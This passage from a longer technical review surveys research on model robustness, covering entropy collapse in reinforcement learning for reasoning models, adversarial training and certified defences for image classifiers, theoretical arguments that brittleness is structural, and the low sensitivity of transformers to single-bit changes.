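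Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), however, found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that reinforcement learning improved pass@k, even for large k, in a model already trained on a stronger model's answers. They recommend choosing the sampling temperature during training so that the temperature-adjusted entropy stays near 0.3.

In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both reliability and diversity on five mathematics tests, sampling eight answers per problem at T = 1 with top-p at 0.7. On the easiest, MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 62% to 86%, while pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight, rose only from 89% to 94%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more consistently solving problems that the base model could already solve sometimes.

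Training suffers when entropy gets too low, because the sampled answers become so similar that there is little to learn from comparing them. In Yang and colleagues' runs, progress slowed considerably after entropy collapsed. Their remedy started from a checkpoint with entropy below 0.08 nats and trained the model to produce at T = 1 the probabilities that the checkpoint gave at T = 1.2. In a choice between two tokens at 98.5% and 1.5%, this changes the probabilities to 97% and 3% and raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.13 nats, close to the recovery they report.

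They then resumed reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the five tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B pass@8 | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.7% | 35.9% | 17.9% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| The same, sampling at T = 1.2 after the collapse | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| The same, with entropy restored in the model | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

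Restoring entropy improved results by 2 to 3 points. It beat sampling at a higher temperature by only 0.6 to 2.1 points, and this difference is uncertain because three of the five tests have just 30 problems each.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has to lose entropy to get better. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs,

R = −a × exp(H) + b

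where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, performance rises only as entropy falls, and it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs that rewarded entropy to different degrees, and the one with the larger reward avoided collapse better and did better on tests. The formula therefore seems to describe a common way of training and not a fixed limit.

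*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that entropy collapse was associated with poorer calibration: the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely. A model that has lost entropy may therefore repeat a wrong answer with high confidence, which increases agreement between runs without improving reliability.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

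Image classifiers offer a longer record of training against perturbations. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, J its loss, x an image and y the image's label. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change δ to the image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero.

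Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

x_next = project(x_now + α × sign(gradient of J))

The projection moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. With seven steps per image, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The table shows the results for a large network on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

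| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training against PGD raised accuracy under that attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points. The network trained on one-step examples did better on images attacked the same way than on unaltered ones, probably because the attack left a pattern that revealed the label, but it failed completely against PGD. A defence can therefore look almost perfect when tested only against the attack used in training.

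Size helped here too. A network with layers a tenth as wide, also trained against PGD, scored 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under attack. The extra width recovered much of the lost clean accuracy but added only about 2 points of accuracy under attack.

### Guarantees from added noise

Testing a network against known attacks can reveal failures but cannot prove that it is robust, because a stronger attack may exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method with a guarantee that holds against any attack of limited size. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. It resembles majority voting for language models, except that the randomness is in the input.

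If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then no change shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 95% and 5%, R is 0.41.

The guarantee comes from comparing margin and slope, as before. Shifting the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change abruptly. The winning class's share of the vote, measured in standard deviations, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. The Lipschitz constant is therefore known exactly for any network, without the enormous product of layer limits that made Szegedy and colleagues' guarantee so weak.

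On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5. Changing every pixel value by one brightness step has length 1.5, so this guarantee does not cover it. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, they could certify 19% of images up to a length of 2, but accuracy without any attack fell to 44%, from 67% at σ = 0.25. The method is also slow, since they used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. Because the vote shares are estimated from these samples, each guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

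### Scaling laws for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much adversarial training can improve with more computation. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the model size, the amount of data and the quality of the artificial images in it, and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they found that earlier researchers had used computation inefficiently. By balancing model size and data better, they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation.

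Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% without one, which put it at the top of RobustBench in 2024. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The previous record was about 71%. In 2017, Madry and colleagues reached 45.8% against a weaker attack with the same limit of 8/255, so the progress over seven years was at least 28 points. On ImageNet, the leading entry in early 2024 had 59.6% accuracy under attack, with a limit half as large.

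The fitted curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling alone can't practically improve much on their record and can never reach 100%. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some attacks had changed the tiny images so much that they no longer showed their original class. If people recognise every image that the network gets right, 90% accuracy means that they misclassify more than a third of the images that fool it.

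The 10 points above the 90% ceiling seem to be lost to faulty test images, and the network, at 74%, trails people by only 16 points. However, the human study was small, and the fitted curve describes only the training methods that produced its data, so a new method could have a different one.

### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

Robustness gained by training on one kind of perturbation often carries over only partly to others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, which noise affects, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and reduced contrast change.

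Training against several kinds of change at once helps, but with a trade-off. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against more than one type of attack withstood each type less well than networks trained against that type alone. They also proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, because the features that survive one attack are the ones another attack can exploit.

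One of the methods that Sadrieh tested penalises a language model for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different wordings. In both Llama models, it produced the closest agreement across wordings of any method on the training tasks, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks. The kind of edit also matters. In Qin and colleagues' tests, 9 of 10 dense models were more sensitive to added punctuation than to changed capital letters, while 5 of 6 sparse models were more sensitive to the capitals, although most of these differences were small. Progress on text does not guarantee the same progress on pictures, since most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam were visual.

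## Arguments that brittleness is structural

The claim that brittleness is structural can mean three things. The first is that every possible classifier is brittle because of how the data lie in space. The second is that every network is brittle if it is below a certain size or trained on too few examples. The third is that robust networks exist, but the usual way of training rarely finds them. Bigger models or more data can help in the second case, and better training can help in the third, but none of these can help in the first.

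| Argument | What it applies to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Errors lie close to most points in high dimensions | Any classifier | The data vary in very many directions |
| High accuracy depends on fragile features | Any highly accurate classifier | Sturdy features alone are less accurate |
| A smooth fit takes many parameters | Any model of a given size | The model fits noise in the labels |
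| Robust learning takes more examples | Any training method with a given supply of data | Each feature is very noisy |
| Training rewards fragile features | Networks trained in the usual way | Training ignores worst-case changes |

### Errors close to every point

In a space with many dimensions, even a small set can lie close to most points. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this with two concentric spheres, of radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. The attack moves the point only along its own sphere, so the right answer never changes.

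On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For n = 500 that is 0.045, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator, wherever the north pole is placed. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of this sphere and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. The cap's edge is then 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104. A typical point is therefore only about 0.1 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

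A cap keeps the errors as far away as possible on average, so errors in any other arrangement would be closer. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the share of the sphere that the model gets wrong and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations.

| Share misclassified | Distance, 500 dimensions | Distance, 150,528 dimensions |
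|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 | 0.015 |

From the first row to the last, errors become ten million times rarer, but the distance grows only by a factor of 2.6. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million test points. Their attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18.

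The bound applies to any classifier that makes errors, but not to a perfect one. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which multiplies the square of each rotated coordinate by a coefficient and adds up the results. For a typical point, this sum is close to the average of the 500 coefficients, so the network is almost always right if that average is right. To be right everywhere, it needs every coefficient to lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, the trained network met this condition. With a million examples, most of the coefficients were outside the range, and an attacker could cause errors by moving a point in the corresponding directions.

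The researchers also started with a perfect network, with all the coefficients set correctly, and continued training it. The average loss improved, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Part of the brittleness on the spheres therefore comes from training that rewards average performance.

### Do real images fill the space?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a related result that does not start from an error rate. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The share of its points that are both correctly classified and safe from moves of length ε is at most

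0.63 × V × exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2)

where V is the density of the class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and V = 2, at most 0.006% of points are safe. With V = 1,000 the limit is 3%, and with V = 1 million the formula exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

One objection is that some of these results count a label change as adversarial even when the correct label changes too. Suppose one class fills the northern half of the sphere and the other the southern half, which gives V = 2. A classifier that divides them exactly at the equator never makes a mistake, yet more than 99.99% of points count as vulnerable because a short move takes them across the equator. These label changes are correct, so they are not brittleness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates results based on this broader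 definition from those that start from a region of actual errors.

The other objection is that real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues put the safe share at no more than

U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class. U equals 1 only if the pixels are independent and evenly spread, like television static. Suppose instead that the surrounding pixels narrow each value to half its range. A class with 150,528 values then fills at most 1/2^150,528 of the space, and U is at least 2^150,528. The formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, which means moving every value by a third of its full range. Such a change is no longer small.

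Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions need not make robustness harder to achieve. They enlarged the MNIST images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length. Ordinary classifiers became easier to fool on larger images, but adversarially trained ones followed the prediction, so the extra fragility came from training. Even after adversarial training, however, classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to fool than those for digits with about the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, and say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question.

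For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found that an error rate alone can't explain the brittleness. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier could therefore make about as many errors with those errors five times as far away. This is possible because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that natural images may lie well inside the region of their class, in which case arguments about points near the boundary don't apply to them.

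Human vision is another reason to doubt that brittleness to tiny changes is unavoidable. People still see a panda in the altered photograph that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon, so the picture contains enough information for the right answer. People may have adversarial examples of their own, but nobody can search for them by calculating gradients through a person's visual system. People are also less accurate than machines on some image tests. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this may be because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

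The sphere results show that almost every input can be close to an error even when errors are rare, but the results' conditions don't match real images well enough to make brittleness inevitable for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

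Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit that depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples, each a list of d numbers, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output can change, must then be at least of the order of

√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d.

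The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a given one fits the data. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. On suitable high-dimensional data, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it can't be +1 on a large share of the points and −1 on another large share. Its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd / L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd / L², which rearranges to the limit above.

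MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million.

| Parameters | Minimum steepness, √(nd / p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 470,000 | 10 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

These values are only relative, because the theorem leaves out constants. Real digits also vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the requirement falls to between 1 and 9 million parameters. In Madry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

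If the law applies, brittleness is structural for small models and scale can reduce it. But size is only a necessary condition for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke show that about n × d parameters are enough to fit the training data smoothly by placing a smooth bump at each training point, as high as the point's label. In their setting, random points are far apart, so this function returns zero for almost every new point instead of predicting its label. Real networks can also grow without becoming much more robust, as Madry and colleagues' wider CIFAR-10 network did.

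The law assumes that the parameters are not enormous, that the labels are noisy and that smooth functions of the data rarely take values far from their average. Mathematicians call this last property isoperimetry, and an example is data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Stopping training before the model fits the noise avoids the limit. The law is therefore less relevant to a language model that sees most of its training text only once and has little chance to memorise the noise.

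*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) challenges the isoperimetry assumption, arguing that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a limit of the order of n^(1/d) for data without isoperimetry. For MNIST, with d = 784, that limit is 1.01, which rules out almost nothing. The 2026 paper also cites an extension of the original law from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use, so the choice of loss is a less serious objection to the law than the assumption about the data.

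### How many examples robustness takes

Even a large enough network can be brittle if it is trained on too little data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which a model can learn to accurately classify unperturbed inputs from one example but needs many more to become robust.

Suppose each example consists of 10,000 numbers, each with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 4. A simple classifier uses the average of its training examples as its weights, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. Its score favors the correct class by 10,000 on average, however many examples it was trained on. With only one training example, random noise typically shifts this margin by about 1,700, so the classifier is almost always right.

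Now let an attacker change every number by 0.5. The lead falls by 0.5 times the sum of the sizes of the weights:

| Training examples | Average lead | Loss under attack | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,500 | −6,500 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 4,200 |

Weights learned from a single example are mostly noise. The resulting errors largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up. Training on more examples averages the noise away. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when the noise is large enough, no training method can avoid needing these extra examples. For an attack of fixed size, the number of examples needed grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

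Their second construction shows how much the result depends on the data. If every number is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each input to the nearer of the two. This removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are almost black or white. Adding a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST against changes of 0.1.

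Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of new ones. A shortage of training data would produce a gap this large, although a poor training method could also cause it. Bartoldson and colleagues later set a record for accuracy under attack by using artificial images and much more computation, which shows that the original result was not a fixed limit.

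### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which even unlimited data would not make a highly accurate classifier robust. One sturdy feature matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages only 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

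They proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can be right under attack at most 19δ of the time:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature scores 95% with or without an attack. It can do better on ordinary inputs only by using the weak features, which makes it vulnerable. This trade-off holds on these data even for the best possible classifier.

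*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack changes the right answer, so the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples. In the version with 10,000 weak features, shifting them all makes the other class millions of times more likely, even if the sturdy feature still indicates the original class. The trade-off is real if people judge by the sturdy feature alone, but the weak features are also evidence, and the attacker has reversed it.

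Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real classes are close enough together to force such a trade-off. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while attacks usually change each value by at most 0.031. An altered image therefore remains at least 0.181 away from every image of another class, so a classifier that knew all these images and chose the class of the nearest one would withstand every such attack. After a few duplicate or very noisy images were removed, the separation was at least three times the usual attack size in all four datasets they examined.

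Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Their measurements are good evidence that the trade-off is avoidable on these datasets, but they don't show how to learn a robust classifier. The proof requires knowing the distance to every possible image of a class, and a real classifier is trained on only a sample of those images.

The claim that brittleness comes from ordinary training has the most direct experimental support, from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with features that people don't see. But training may not be the only cause, because *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) finds adversarial examples even in untrained networks with random weights. Adversarial training, which changes the objective, removes some of this brittleness, but so far not all of it.

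### Transformers and single-bit flips

Research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provides some evidence to the contrary. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured sensitivity on strings of zeros and ones. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings.

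Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even, is the most sensitive function possible. The string 1011 has three ones, and flipping any of its four bits makes the number even. Majority asks whether there are more ones than zeros, so a single flip matters only when the counts are almost equal. For strings of 101 bits, the sensitivities are:

| Function | Average | Lowest | Highest |
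|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Majority | 8 | 0 | 51 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tended to compute functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 strings with random labels until they made no errors, and the transformers again learned less sensitive functions. When the correct answer depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers still learned the rule almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels.

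Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that, on long inputs, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function stops doing so after tiny changes to its parameters. The parameter settings that compute such functions occupy very little of the space that training searches. Some of their transformers learned parity on 25 bits, but the solutions became more fragile as the strings got longer. Writing out intermediate results avoided the problem, because each step then depended only on the next bit and the recorded parity of the bits before it.

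Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity, because its average sensitivity grows little faster than the square root of the input length. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that can, using realistic components. The difficulty for deeper networks is therefore finding the solution by training.

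*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from averages to individual strings. It proves that, once inputs are long enough, almost every setting of a transformer's parameters has some strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, so almost no transformer can compute either function at every length. In the paper's experiments, however, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths. The theorem may apply only at lengths far beyond that of any real prompt.

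None of this guarantees stable answers to real prompts. A function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive on some inputs. For majority, half the bits matter when the vote is close. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) found that influence was similarly concentrated in a few positions in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. In passages of 256 tokens, every token had some influence on the output, but only five to ten each had at least a tenth of the total, and the first and last tokens had the most. An edit may therefore do almost nothing in one place and change the answer in another.

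Rewording also changes many tokens at once. If each changed token had an independent 1% chance of altering the answer, changing 30 of them would alter it about 26% of the time. The theory mostly covers random bit strings as input and a single output, whereas a language model takes structured text as input and produces long answers.

Low sensitivity can also cause errors when a small edit to the input should change the answer, as in the altered programming exercises. Hahn and Rofin therefore expect transformers to generalise well only on tasks where few small edits change the correct answer.
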